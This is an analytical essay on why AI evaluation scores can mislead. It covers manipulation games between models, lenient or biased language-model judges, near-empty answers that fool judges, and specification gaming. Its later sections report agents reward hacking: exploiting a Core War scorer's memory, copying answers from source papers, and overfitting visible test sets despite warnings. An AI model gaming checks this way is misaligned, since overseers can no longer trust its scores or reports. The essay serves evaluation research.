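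The UK AISI documentation also describes a rerun with GPT-4o, which played one game for each of 20 codewords.

| Outcome | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 7 | 35% |
| Loss | 6 | 30% |
| Manipulator said the codeword first | 4 | 20% |
| Partner identified the codeword | 3 | 15% |

The 35% is close to OpenAI's 30%, but with 20 games the margin of error is about 21 percentage points, so the rerun is only a rough check. If GPT-4o had followed the rules and not said the codeword in those four games, and had won them as often as the other sixteen, its win rate would have risen to about 44%, slightly above o1's 40%, without any improvement in manipulation. Some of o1's lead over GPT-4o could therefore come from following the rules more reliably, much as forfeits inflated the gaps between models in LLM Chess. A breakdown of OpenAI's 1,600 games into the same four outcomes would show whether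 it does.

### MakeMePay and partners who want to give

OpenAI's companion test, MakeMePay, has a similar weakness. The model under test plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays a mark who has just received $100 and been told to use it rationally. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and measured how often the mark paid and how much of the available money it handed over.

| Con artist | Conversations with a payment | Share of all money extracted | Average payment, when there was one |
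|---|---|---|---|
| o1, without safety measures | 24% | 5% | About $21 |
| o1, with safety measures | 27% | 4% | About $15 |
| o3-mini, without safety measures | 79% | 9% | About $11 |

The averages in the last column follow from the other two. Any payment counts as a success, even a few dollars given out of politeness. o3-mini got paid about three times as often as o1 without safety measures (79% to 24%), but its payments were smaller on average, so its lead in money was only 9% to 5%.

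The mark's instructions also affect the result. UK AISI's *Make Me Pay* offers three versions of the mark. The default version is careful but not unduly suspicious. The "guarded" mark is told that the other player will try to deceive it and that it must not give money away for any reason. The "generous" mark is set up to give its money away as soon as possible, so a con artist can succeed against it without any manipulation. A useful control for the default mark would have the other model ask for a donation without deception. If the mark paid about as often, the original result would reflect its willingness to give rather than the con artist's skill at manipulation. Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI reports such a control.

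Critics of MakeMePay also question whether its results apply to people. OpenAI states that one model manipulates another in the test, but it also calls the test a measure of "manipulative capabilities", and some readers have taken the scores as evidence about persuading humans. One critic asked what experiments show that MakeMePay predicts how well a model manipulates a person. TakeOverBench raises the same doubt about MakeMeSay and recommends controlled experiments with human participants. A phrase that reliably makes GPT-4o hand over money may work only because of a quirk in GPT-4o, so a model that found it could score well without being any more dangerous to people.

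### Twenty Questions by alphabetical order

In MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, the partner doesn't know it is helping the other model win. In Twenty Questions, the partner helps deliberately, and the two players can agree on a method that lets them win without the skill the game is meant to test.

Kaggle ran a contest in 2024 in which programs played 20 Questions in pairs. One program knew a secret word and answered yes or no, and the other asked questions and tried to guess the word. According to Kumar's *Large Language Models(LLM) for Automating 20 Questions Game*, the software paired each program with a random partner of similar rating, and each pair competed against another pair. The contest tested deductive reasoning, efficient information gathering and collaboration.

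Players normally narrow down the word by its meaning, with questions such as whether it is alive or fits in a pocket. But some entrants found that they could do without a language model altogether, according to Polly (2024), in *Playing Dialogue-Based Games with Large Language Models*. Their programs used a large dictionary of nouns and asked whether the secret word came before or after a given word in alphabetical order. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining words, so twenty answers are enough to distinguish

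2²⁰ = 1,048,576 words

A list of 2,000 common nouns would take only eleven questions.

Questions about meaning rarely divide the possibilities so evenly. If only a fifth of the words on the list name living things, the answer to "Is it alive?" provides on average 0.72 times as much information as an even split. Twenty such questions could distinguish only about 22,000 words. Many questions about meaning also have no clear answer, and a wrong answer can mislead the questioner for the rest of the game. A partner that answers each question correctly 95% of the time gets all twenty right in only 36% of games. A short program can compare spellings without error, so the alphabetical method avoids wrong answers when the partner's program supports it.

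The contest limited entrants to one modest graphics card and 60 seconds per turn, and the language models that could run under those limits were much weaker players. In Polly's own games, without alphabetical search, Llama 3 70B won 23% of the time and smaller models won about 10%.

*A Kaggle Competition Approach with Large Language Models*, by an entrant who used only a small language model and did not lead, reports that most of the top entries mixed in other methods, such as word statistics. Polly adds that some entries began with a fixed series of questions and switched to a language model later, and that many of the best entries built on language models had trained on games written by other models. Neither account gives the final places of the programs that used alphabetical order, so it is unclear how many of the top places they took.

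### When a shortcut is skilled play

The alphabetical method broke no rule, and in one respect it was excellent play. It gathers information as efficiently as yes-or-no answers allow and relies on cooperation between partners, two of the skills the contest tested. Bridge players also use agreed bids whose meaning has little to do with their literal words, and nobody considers this a failure to understand bridge.

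This method defeats the test if the evaluator wants to know whether a model understands what words mean and can ask good questions about them. A program that knows only spelling would win at least as often as a player with that understanding, so a win would not be evidence of it. As with strategies in a harness, credit also depends on who found the method, and people found it in the Kaggle contest. A language model that proposed the method without a hint and got an unfamiliar partner to use it would show insight into the game, but not into the meaning of the secret word.

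The same reasoning applies to the search for liars. A Carrot that votes against players who make baseless accusations is using a cue that comes from the Parsnip's incentive to shift suspicion onto someone else. That cue would probably still work with different models in the seats, and perhaps with people. A Carrot that votes against players whose writing seems unfamiliar is relying on the designer's choice of models, and it loses its advantage when the same model plays every seat. If an evaluator can remove a cue by rearranging the game without making the intended skill less useful, wins that depend on the cue should not count as evidence of that skill.

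For Twenty Questions, an evaluator could forbid questions about spelling, but players might invent another code. A safer option is a neutral partner that no entrant has programmed and that answers only questions about meaning. The evaluator could also run a control, like the Carrot-Parsnip games without a liar, by giving both players a list of meaningless invented words. A questioner that relies on meaning would have nothing to ask about, while one that relies on alphabetical order would win as often as before.

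## How human and language-model judges award wins wrongly

In Twenty Questions, a program can check whether a guess matches the secret word. When a human or language model judges the result instead, a player can win without the intended skill if the judge makes a mistake.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed the best-known game of this kind in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The interrogator then judges which one is human. The machine wins if it is chosen, so it would win 50% of the time if the interrogator guessed at random.

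*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes each. The participants were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the human witness. Judges saw their conversations with the human and the machine side by side.

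The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some recent news and other facts that people would know. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, some games used ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that uses simple rules to build its replies from keywords.

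| Machine | Win rate, student judges | Win rate, Prolific judges | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This condition is easier to meet in a small sample, where only a large shortfall is significant. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 42% of its 76 games before Prolific judges, which was not significantly below 50%. A win rate significantly above 50% is much better evidence, and GPT-4.5 with the persona achieved this with both groups of judges.

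### What ELIZA's wins show

Judges chose ELIZA, which has no understanding of a conversation, over a real person in 23% of games. Leniency in the strict sense can't explain this, because a judge who found both witnesses convincing still had to reject one. Carelessness could explain it if enough judges guessed at random. ELIZA would win half of those guesses, so if all the other judges chose correctly, guesses would have to make up about 47% of verdicts for it to win 23% of games.

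Guessing pulls every win rate toward 50%, so it can make a poor imitator look better, but it can't explain why GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. If 47% of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 had also been guesses, judges would have had to choose it in about 93% of the remaining games.

The judges' written comments suggest that many of them had reasons for their verdicts. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that these judges were applying beliefs about how AI systems behave, and that gullibility is at most part of the explanation. Their argument is convincing, but ELIZA's wins are still false positives, and judges with mistaken beliefs about AI can be as unreliable as careless ones.

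ELIZA's 23% win rate is also a better baseline than 0% for a machine without conversational skill. Against that baseline, one win by GPT-4.5 with the persona is evidence of such skill by a factor of about 3 (0.73 ÷ 0.23), and one win by LLaMa with the basic prompt by a factor of only about 1.6.

### Style and intelligence

Turing imagined that judges would ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In this study, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, while they made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned the witness's language, such as a typo (27%), or the flow of the conversation (23%). Judges were right most often when they said something bizarre or tried to make the witness ignore its instructions, although these tactics were rare and those who used them may have been better judges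 anyway.

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The model was the same, so the difference came from instructions that people had written and selected in earlier trials. Because the harness provided this help, a win is poor evidence of general intelligence.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks of style alone could not have been enough for the models to pass the Turing test, because a machine has to appear more human than half of the real people it faces. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model coached in style can beat uncoached people if judges choose largely by style. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Their results give much better support to their suggestion that the test measures how humanlike a witness seems.

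### Longer games and another language

Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games of 15 minutes each, since five minutes gives judges little time to expose an imitator. The judges came from Prolific, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. ELIZA won 17%. Even with the extra time, judges did not reliably identify the language models, though these games cannot show how experts or judges with a cash incentive would do.

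*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Finnish test with a similar result. The researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The model met the passing criterion the researchers had set in advance, but the sample is small. The margin of error for the 33 decided verdicts is about 17 percentage points, so judges who can pick out the machine two-thirds of the time could have produced this result.

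### Language models judge the same conversations

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models transcripts of 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute Turing test games and asked which witness was human. The original human judges had been right in 54.6% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%.

The persona prompt misled them too.

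| Judge | Chose the AI, no persona prompt | Chose the AI, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original human judges | 31% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 41% |

With the persona prompt, the AI witnesses would win 60% of these games when humans judge and 41% when Opus 4.6 judges the same conversations. A win rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the player.

GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, chose correctly in 89.4% of pairs, and the persona prompt hardly affected its results. But it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, whose output is nothing like a modern language model's, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognized ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues note that the best judges are newer than the AI witnesses and may have been trained on their text, so they might do worse against models of their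 own generation.

A judge who sees one conversation at a time can accept every witness as human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models as judges of spoken dialogues, one dialogue at a time. Their average accuracy was 45%, compared with 73% for people. Several models classified most dialogues as conversations between humans, and a judge that does this would let nearly any machine win.

### How a judge's errors change the win rate

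Suppose a player truly succeeds in a share p of its games. The judge accepts a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures, so f measures its leniency. The evaluation then records a win rate of

recorded win rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model truly wins 20% of its games (p), and the judge records a win for 95% of those games (s) and for 15% of the failures (f). The recorded win rate is then 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.31, or 31%. Failures account for 12 of those 31 percentage points, so about two in five recorded wins are false positives, even though the judge classifies 87% of all games correctly.

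The same judge would record a 15% win rate for a player that never succeeded and 95% for one that always did. It overstates true success rates below 75% and understates those above. These errors help weak players most and shrink the measured differences between players.

An evaluator who knows s and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (recorded win rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, the correction gives (0.31 − 0.15) ÷ (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.20. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges and estimate s and f from a sample of cases that both people and the judge have assessed.

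The correction divides by s − f, so it becomes useless when a judge accepts failures almost as often as successes. Isaza-Giraldo, Bala and Pereira (2025), in *Meta-Evaluating Local LLMs*, found such a judge for *En-join*, a game about sharing energy within a community. The player types a solution to a problem, and a small language model replies with "Success!" or "Fail". The researchers and an energy expert prepared nine adequate and nine inadequate answers, and five models judged each answer 20 times.

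Mistral 7B accepted 90% of the adequate answers and 84% of the inadequate ones. A player that gave only inadequate answers would therefore win 84% of the time, and one that gave only adequate answers would win 90% of the time. A single win is weak evidence of an adequate answer, because adequate answers win only 1.07 times as often as inadequate ones (0.90 ÷ 0.84). In one problem, the player has to name evening activities that a household could move to sunny hours, when its solar panels produce the most power. Playing acoustic guitar uses no electricity, but Mistral accepted "Play acoustic guitar" all 20 times.

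The best judge, Phi-4, was right 79% of the time, but it also misjudged the guitar. On a problem about air conditioning, it accepted only 20% of the adequate answers, so it could be too lenient in one part of the game and too strict in another. Eighteen answers are too few to measure these models' general error rates, but they do show that a designer should test a judge on every level before letting it decide who wins.

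### When the judge treats players differently

A judge that is equally lenient toward everyone still tends to put players in the right order. Uneven leniency is worse. Take two players that each succeed 20% of the time and a judge that accepts 95% of either player's successes. If it accepts 5% of the first player's failures and 25% of the second's, the recorded win rates are

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 23%

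0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 39%

The second player might write more fluently, so that its failures look more like successes. Playing more games would not remove the 16-point gap, because it comes from the judge rather than from luck.

Correcting both scores with the judge's average leniency of 15% would widen the false gap from 16 points to 20, because the estimates would be (0.23 − 0.15) ÷ 0.80 = 10% and (0.39 − 0.15) ÷ 0.80 = 30%. With a separate value of f for each player, the formula correctly gives 20% for both.

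Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with real models. He had two language models judge answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to mathematics and biology exam questions. He measures a judge's quality with Youden's J, which equals s − f. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3's answers | J for Qwen 2.5's answers |
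|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a J of 0.09 multiplies any remaining error by about eleven. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. Even in mathematics, where the two models were only 0.3 points apart, Mistral Large's raw verdicts showed a 4.6-point gap in the opposite direction.

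### CrucibleBench

Unlike exam questions, social behaviour usually has no answer key. CrucibleBench, which a group of friends built in their spare time in 2026, scores a model's social behaviour in a text world with twelve rooms and four computer-controlled characters. The model has to win a character's trust in one task and identify a character in disguise in the other. Only the model is told its objective.

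The group tested 13 models from eight companies. Each model played each of the two tasks 25 times, with 50 turns per run. The 650 runs cost about $99 in total. The program used fixed rules to score every run on pursuit of the goal, social adaptation, strategic sophistication and *world grounding*. Two of the four scores relied heavily on a small language model, Gemini Flash Lite, which labelled the intent of each of the player's remarks and whether it was a *probe*, an attempt to get information that would help with the objective.

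To check these labels, the group had a second language model label the same material. On whether a remark was a probe, the two judges agreed 50.3% of the time. Two judges can agree quite often by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For probes, kappa was 0.04, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 48% agreement. For intent, the judges agreed on 18.9% of labels, with a kappa of 0.11. Their agreement on whether a remark was friendly or hostile was moderate.

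The average hid large differences between the players. In *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?*, Davisb135, one of the creators, reports that agreement ranged from 22% for one model to 85% for another. Even 85% agreement may not mean that the labels were reliable. If a model rarely probes and both judges independently answer "no" 92% of the time, they will agree on about 85% of its remarks by chance.

The group then removed the two scores that depended most on the judge and ranked the models again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the old one, where 1 would mean no change. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third place to ninth. It belongs to the same family as the judge, so the judge may have favoured it, but Davisb135 rightly says that this is not proof of bias. Even if the largest fall among the thirteen models had nothing to do with the judge's family, there would be at least a 1 in 13 chance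 of it happening to a model from that family.

The fall could have other causes. The scores the group removed were meant to measure different abilities from the ones that remained, so even a perfect judge could have produced a different order. The top models' margins of error also overlapped, so luck could have moved some of them by several places. Nobody compared either judge's labels with a human's, so the low agreement shows that at least one judge was unreliable, but not which one.

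The judge's labels also affected the game itself by raising or lowering each character's trust and suspicion, which changed how that character treated the player. If the judge mistook a friendly remark for a probe, the character could become suspicious and withhold a fact the model needed, and the model would actually fail to reach its goal. Rescoring the same transcript would not remove the effects of the mistake. The evaluators would have to play the games again with another judge or with fixed rules for trust.

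### Leniency and empty answers

Many language-model judges accept an answer when in doubt. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) studied this with trivia questions, where people almost always agree on what is correct. Nine models answered 400 questions, and people and language models marked the answers.

For each judge, they estimated how often its verdict followed the truth and how often it said "correct" the rest of the time. We can use these two numbers to calculate s and f, and then the score the judge would give to players that are right 20% or 80% of the time.

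| Judge | Successes accepted (s) | Failures accepted (f) | Score if truly 20% | Score if truly 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 9% | 26% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 12% | 29% | 81% |
| Llama 2 70B | Almost 100% | 34% | 47% | 86% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 74% | 6% | 20% | 60% |

JudgeLM 7B would score the weak player correctly only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel at that level. It would underrate the strong player by 20 points. An evaluator who checked this judge only on weak players would wrongly conclude that it was accurate.

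Incomplete answers were the hardest to judge correctly. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of answers that were too vague, such as "Edward" when a question about the Tudor monarchs required "Edward VI". Similarly, a lenient judge in a social game could accept a player's vague accusation as a correct identification.

Some judges accept answers with no content. Thakur and colleagues submitted "Yes" or "Sure" to every question, and Llama 2 70B marked a substantial number of these replies correct. They suspect that the judge graded the answer key instead of the reply. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty answers on newer models. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time on some questions. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were also vulnerable, but judges that the researchers had trained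 to resist such answers accepted almost none.

Evaluators can use empty answers as a baseline, just as they would use a random player in a game. If an answer consisting only of a colon wins 35% of the time, a model that wins 40% has shown hardly any skill.

### Order, length and family

A judge comparing two answers may prefer the one it reads first or the longer one, and a language-model judge may also prefer an answer by a related model. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always come first will beat an equally good model 60% of the time. Evaluators can cancel this effect by showing the judge every pair in both orders. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer may also contain more useful information. One test is to pad an answer with sentences that add no information and see whether it wins more often.

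Many evaluators tell the judge to be fair. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, includes a prompt telling the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers and the names of the assistants. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't show that the judge can comply, so the evaluator still needs to swap the order of the answers and compare the verdicts.

Language-model judges have improved since most of these weaknesses were found. On the Turing test transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 40% of the time, GPT-5.1 up to 68% and GPT-5.5 up to 76%. The findings about "Yes" and punctuation come from models that companies have since replaced, and the early studies of order and length date from 2023. These results are reasons to test a current judge, but they do not show that the strongest models of late 2026 still make these mistakes. Testing a judge with empty answers takes only a few minutes.

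Evidence from 2026 also indicates that style misleads judges and that their accuracy depends on whose answers they are judging. The persona prompt fooled Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and Fiedler found a large difference between players for the recent Gemma 4 31B. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2026 study in which judges had to detect AI agents that falsely claimed to have finished a task. Confident wording swayed the judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

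### Checking a sample by hand

The most reliable remedy is to have people check some of the judge's verdicts. In the example with a recorded win rate of 31%, an evaluator who played 1,000 games and ignored the judge's errors would report a margin of error of about 3 points. The true rate of 20% would be far outside that range. Lee and colleagues calculate a margin that also includes the uncertainty about the judge. Leaving out some small adjustments, and writing r for the recorded win rate, it is

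1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m₀ + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁) ÷ (s − f)

Here n is the number of games that only the judge assessed, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the human-checked sample. With 100 of each, the corrected estimate is 20% with a margin of 8 points. With 160 failures and 40 successes, the margin falls to just under 7 points, because most of the uncertainty in this example comes from estimating how often the judge marks failures as successes. Lee and colleagues recommend checking about ten cases of each kind first, then deciding how to divide the rest.

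A random sample of 200 games by this player would contain about 160 failures and 40 successes. But once people have marked those games, the evaluator could report their verdicts alone, with a margin of only 5.5 points. For a judge this lenient, the correction is therefore worse than not using the judge, unless the evaluator can reuse the same sample for many players. Reuse is safe only if the judge treats those players alike, and Fiedler's results show that an evaluator can't assume this.

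A method called PPI++ uses both sets of verdicts. It starts with the human verdicts and adjusts them by what the judge found in the other games:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other games − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ (lambda) is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people. Suppose people accept 18% of the games in the sample, while the judge accepts 28% of the same games and 31% of the others. The sample was apparently a little harder than average for the player, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate rises to 19.5%. With 200 checked games and 1,000 others, the margin of error is about 4 points. PPI++ requires people to check a sample for every player, which takes more work but prevents a judge that is more lenient toward some players from distorting the comparison. In Fiedler's simulations, it remained dependable even when the judge was poor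 or treated the two models differently.

All of these methods assume that the human judges are right. That is reasonable for trivia, where Thakur and colleagues found that individual human markers agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time. It is much less reasonable for questions such as who sounds human, where ordinary people chose ELIZA as the human in nearly a quarter of games.

### Several judges, fixed criteria and code

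Evaluators can also ask for several verdicts and take the majority. If three judges each accept 15% of failures and their errors are independent, a majority of them will accept only 6%. In the running example, the recorded win rate would fall from 31% to about 25%. But three verdicts from the same model are not independent. Mistral accepted all three inadequate answers to the solar-panel problem every time, so a majority vote would have accepted them too.

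Judges from different companies are a better choice, although they can still share a weakness, as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did with the persona prompt. Combining methods that fail in different ways helps more. GPTZero was good at detecting the models with a persona, and the language models were good at detecting ELIZA. Evaluators can also use disagreement between such judges to decide which games a person should check first.

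Thakur and colleagues found that longer marking instructions improved the best judges only slightly and made several weaker ones less accurate. Dividing a vague question into specific ones probably works better. Instead of deciding whether an answer in *En-join* is adequate, the judge could check whether it names an activity that uses electricity and whether it moves that activity to a sunnier time of day. An answer about playing the guitar would fail the first check.

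Sediqin and colleagues limit the model's role further. When they audited tasks that AI agents had apparently completed, models only labelled pieces of evidence, and fixed rules determined the verdict. A label counted only if at least two of three votes supported it. Of 84 recorded passes on one benchmark, 19 survived all the checks, which also covered whether the agent could repeat the result. Most of the other 65 failed checks that used no model judgement.

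Evaluators can often replace part of a judge's work with code. A program can check whether a player in MakeMeSay said the codeword, and a game like CrucibleBench can ask the player to name the disguised character so that no judge has to interpret a conversation. Code applies the same rule to every player, but the rule can be too strict. When Thakur and colleagues accepted only answers that exactly matched the key, their program agreed with people far less often than the best language models did. A looser program, which looked for the correct answer anywhere in the reply, ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. A program can also be too lenient, and a badly written one may give credit for an empty submission.

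## Scoring programs that give credit without the intended play

A scoring program records a success whenever a player meets its criterion, even if the player hasn't done what the criterion was meant to test. Researchers call this *specification gaming*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses the narrower term *reward hacking* for cases in which the player targets the scoring mechanism itself.

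Much of the evidence comes from tests of *agents*, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a customer database. A program that scores these tasks has more to check than one that detects checkmate in chess, so there is more room for mistakes. Games that give players similar tools have the same weaknesses.

### Credit for doing nothing

Some scoring faults give a model credit even when it doesn't try to exploit them. WildClawBench, a benchmark of long real-world tasks, includes a task that asks for a useful summary of a book chapter. Shao and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 opened the chapter and then stopped without writing anything. The software's own validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring program still gave it full marks. The model had not looked for a flaw or tried to deceive anyone. Since a program that cannot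 read could also submit nothing, the score is no evidence that the model can summarize a chapter. A simple fix is for the scoring program to give no credit to a submission that fails the validity check.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found a related fault in τ-bench (tau-bench), where an agent handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. But the scoring program passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of them. Impossible requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the do-nothing agent beat an agent running GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

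A fault like this also makes the scores of working agents hard to interpret. Suppose an agent scores 60% on a hundred airline tasks, of which 38 are impossible. It solved only 22 of the 62 solvable tasks (35%) if it passed all the impossible ones, but 60 (97%) if it failed them all. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by scoring the solvable and impossible tasks separately.

In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the airline tasks lack *task validity* because an agent can succeed without the skill being tested, and the chapter summary lacks *outcome validity* because a high score does not mean that the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

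### A Core War program that learned its opponent

Other faults help only a player that finds and uses them. In the programming game Core War, two programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to stop the other from running. A task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, asked an agent to write one generally strong warrior. According to Shao and colleagues, the evaluation played 100 consecutive rounds against each opponent under fixed conditions, and a warrior could carry a small amount of data from one round to the next.

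Claude Opus 4.8 recognized this arrangement and wrote a warrior with two ready-made strategies. The warrior alternated between them in the early rounds, counted the wins for each, and used the more successful one for the remaining rounds. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model earned its score by fitting the evaluation, not through skill at designing warriors. They expect the same program to fail against a different opponent or in an evaluation without memory. They propose varying the opponents and random events and clearing the memory between rounds.

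The warrior would lose its advantage without the memory, but the size of that advantage is unknown because Shao and colleagues give no score for the same warrior without it. With the memory, the warrior could adapt to a different opponent if either of its strategies suited that opponent and the series were long enough, because it learns during each series which strategy works. Some versions of Core War normally provide memory between rounds, and using it there is part of the game. Whether the score is misleading therefore depends on whether the evaluator wanted a warrior that wins a single round or a long match.

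### Exposure, use and a misleading score

Shao and colleagues use the word *protocol* for everything between a task and its score, including the information the agent can see, the tools it can use and the scoring program. *Protocol validity* is their name for the requirement that nobody can earn the score without the intended skill. They break a violation into three steps:

1. **Expose**: the protocol makes a shortcut available, for instance by leaving the answers where the agent can read them.
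2. **Exploit**: the agent uses the shortcut.
3. **Mislead**: the score overstates how well the agent does the intended task.

An auditor needs evidence for each step. An agent may read an exposed answer and then solve the task honestly, in which case its score is sound. The empty summary got a misleading score although the agent exploited nothing. Shao and colleagues therefore record the agent's involvement separately, on a scale from "none" to "engineered", where the agent builds something to exploit the fault.

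They measure the damage as a gap:

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

The empty summary scored 1 with the fault and would score 0 if the program rejected invalid submissions, so G = 1 − 0 = 1.

A small gap between a player's score and what it would have scored by honest play does not make the score trustworthy. Suppose a shortcut gives every player a score of 1. A strong player that would honestly score 0.9 has a gap of 0.1, and a weak player that would honestly score 0.1 has a gap of 0.9. Both score 1, so their scores don't distinguish them. The gap measures only how much one player gained, so an evaluator also needs to know how much other players could have gained from the same shortcut.

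### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues looked for such violations in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks, usually with GPT-5.5 as the auditor. They report problems in 331 of 494 runs (67.0%) on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and in 24 of 36 tasks (66.7%) on AutoLab, which covers research and engineering.

These similar percentages measure different things. On Frontier Science, 494 of 960 attempts succeeded, and about two-thirds of those successes were flagged as suspect. The agents were supposed to derive the answers, but in most of the flagged runs they found the source paper and copied from it. The AutoLab figure of 66.7% is not a rate of reward hacking, because it counts every task in which a shortcut was available, whether or not the agent used it. On one task about sorting numbers quickly, the agent ignored the shortcut and wrote a genuine sorting program.

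Outside Frontier Science, the audit flagged 100 of 1,891 runs, or about 5%. Apart from AutoLab, none of these sets of runs had a flagged rate above 21.7%, and five had no flagged runs. These rates are not typical, because in five of the sets Shao and colleagues had selected runs that already looked suspicious.

They could calculate the gap in only five cases, where it ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 out of a possible 1. The five include the empty summary, a test they built themselves and two cases reported by another team. These cases show that a shortcut can account for most of a score, but not how much shortcuts inflate scores on average. The smallest gap comes from Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403.

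The auditor also made mistakes. In a sample of Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it caught 29 of the 38 that copied from the source (76%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 that derived the answer (17%). The correction for an imperfect judge gives a higher rate of copying than the audit reported:

(0.670 − 0.167) ÷ (0.763 − 0.167) = 0.84

The estimate of 84% is rough, since twelve genuine runs are too few to establish how often the auditor raises false alarms.

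### How often models take a shortcut

A more direct way to measure this is to plant a shortcut and see which agents use it. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three kinds of prediction task. The agents could check their scores on a visible test set, while a hidden test set measured whether their solutions worked on new data. In two kinds of task, the agent could use either a real pattern or a flaw in the data that improved only the visible score. In the third, the labels were random, so no honest method could beat 50% accuracy except by luck.

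Language-model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs with at least one experiment, the rate was 46.8%.

In half of the runs, the instructions warned against this kind of shortcut. The warning lowered the average shortcut rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts slightly more often after the warning. In the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut at least 88% of the time, so ignorance does not explain most of these runs.

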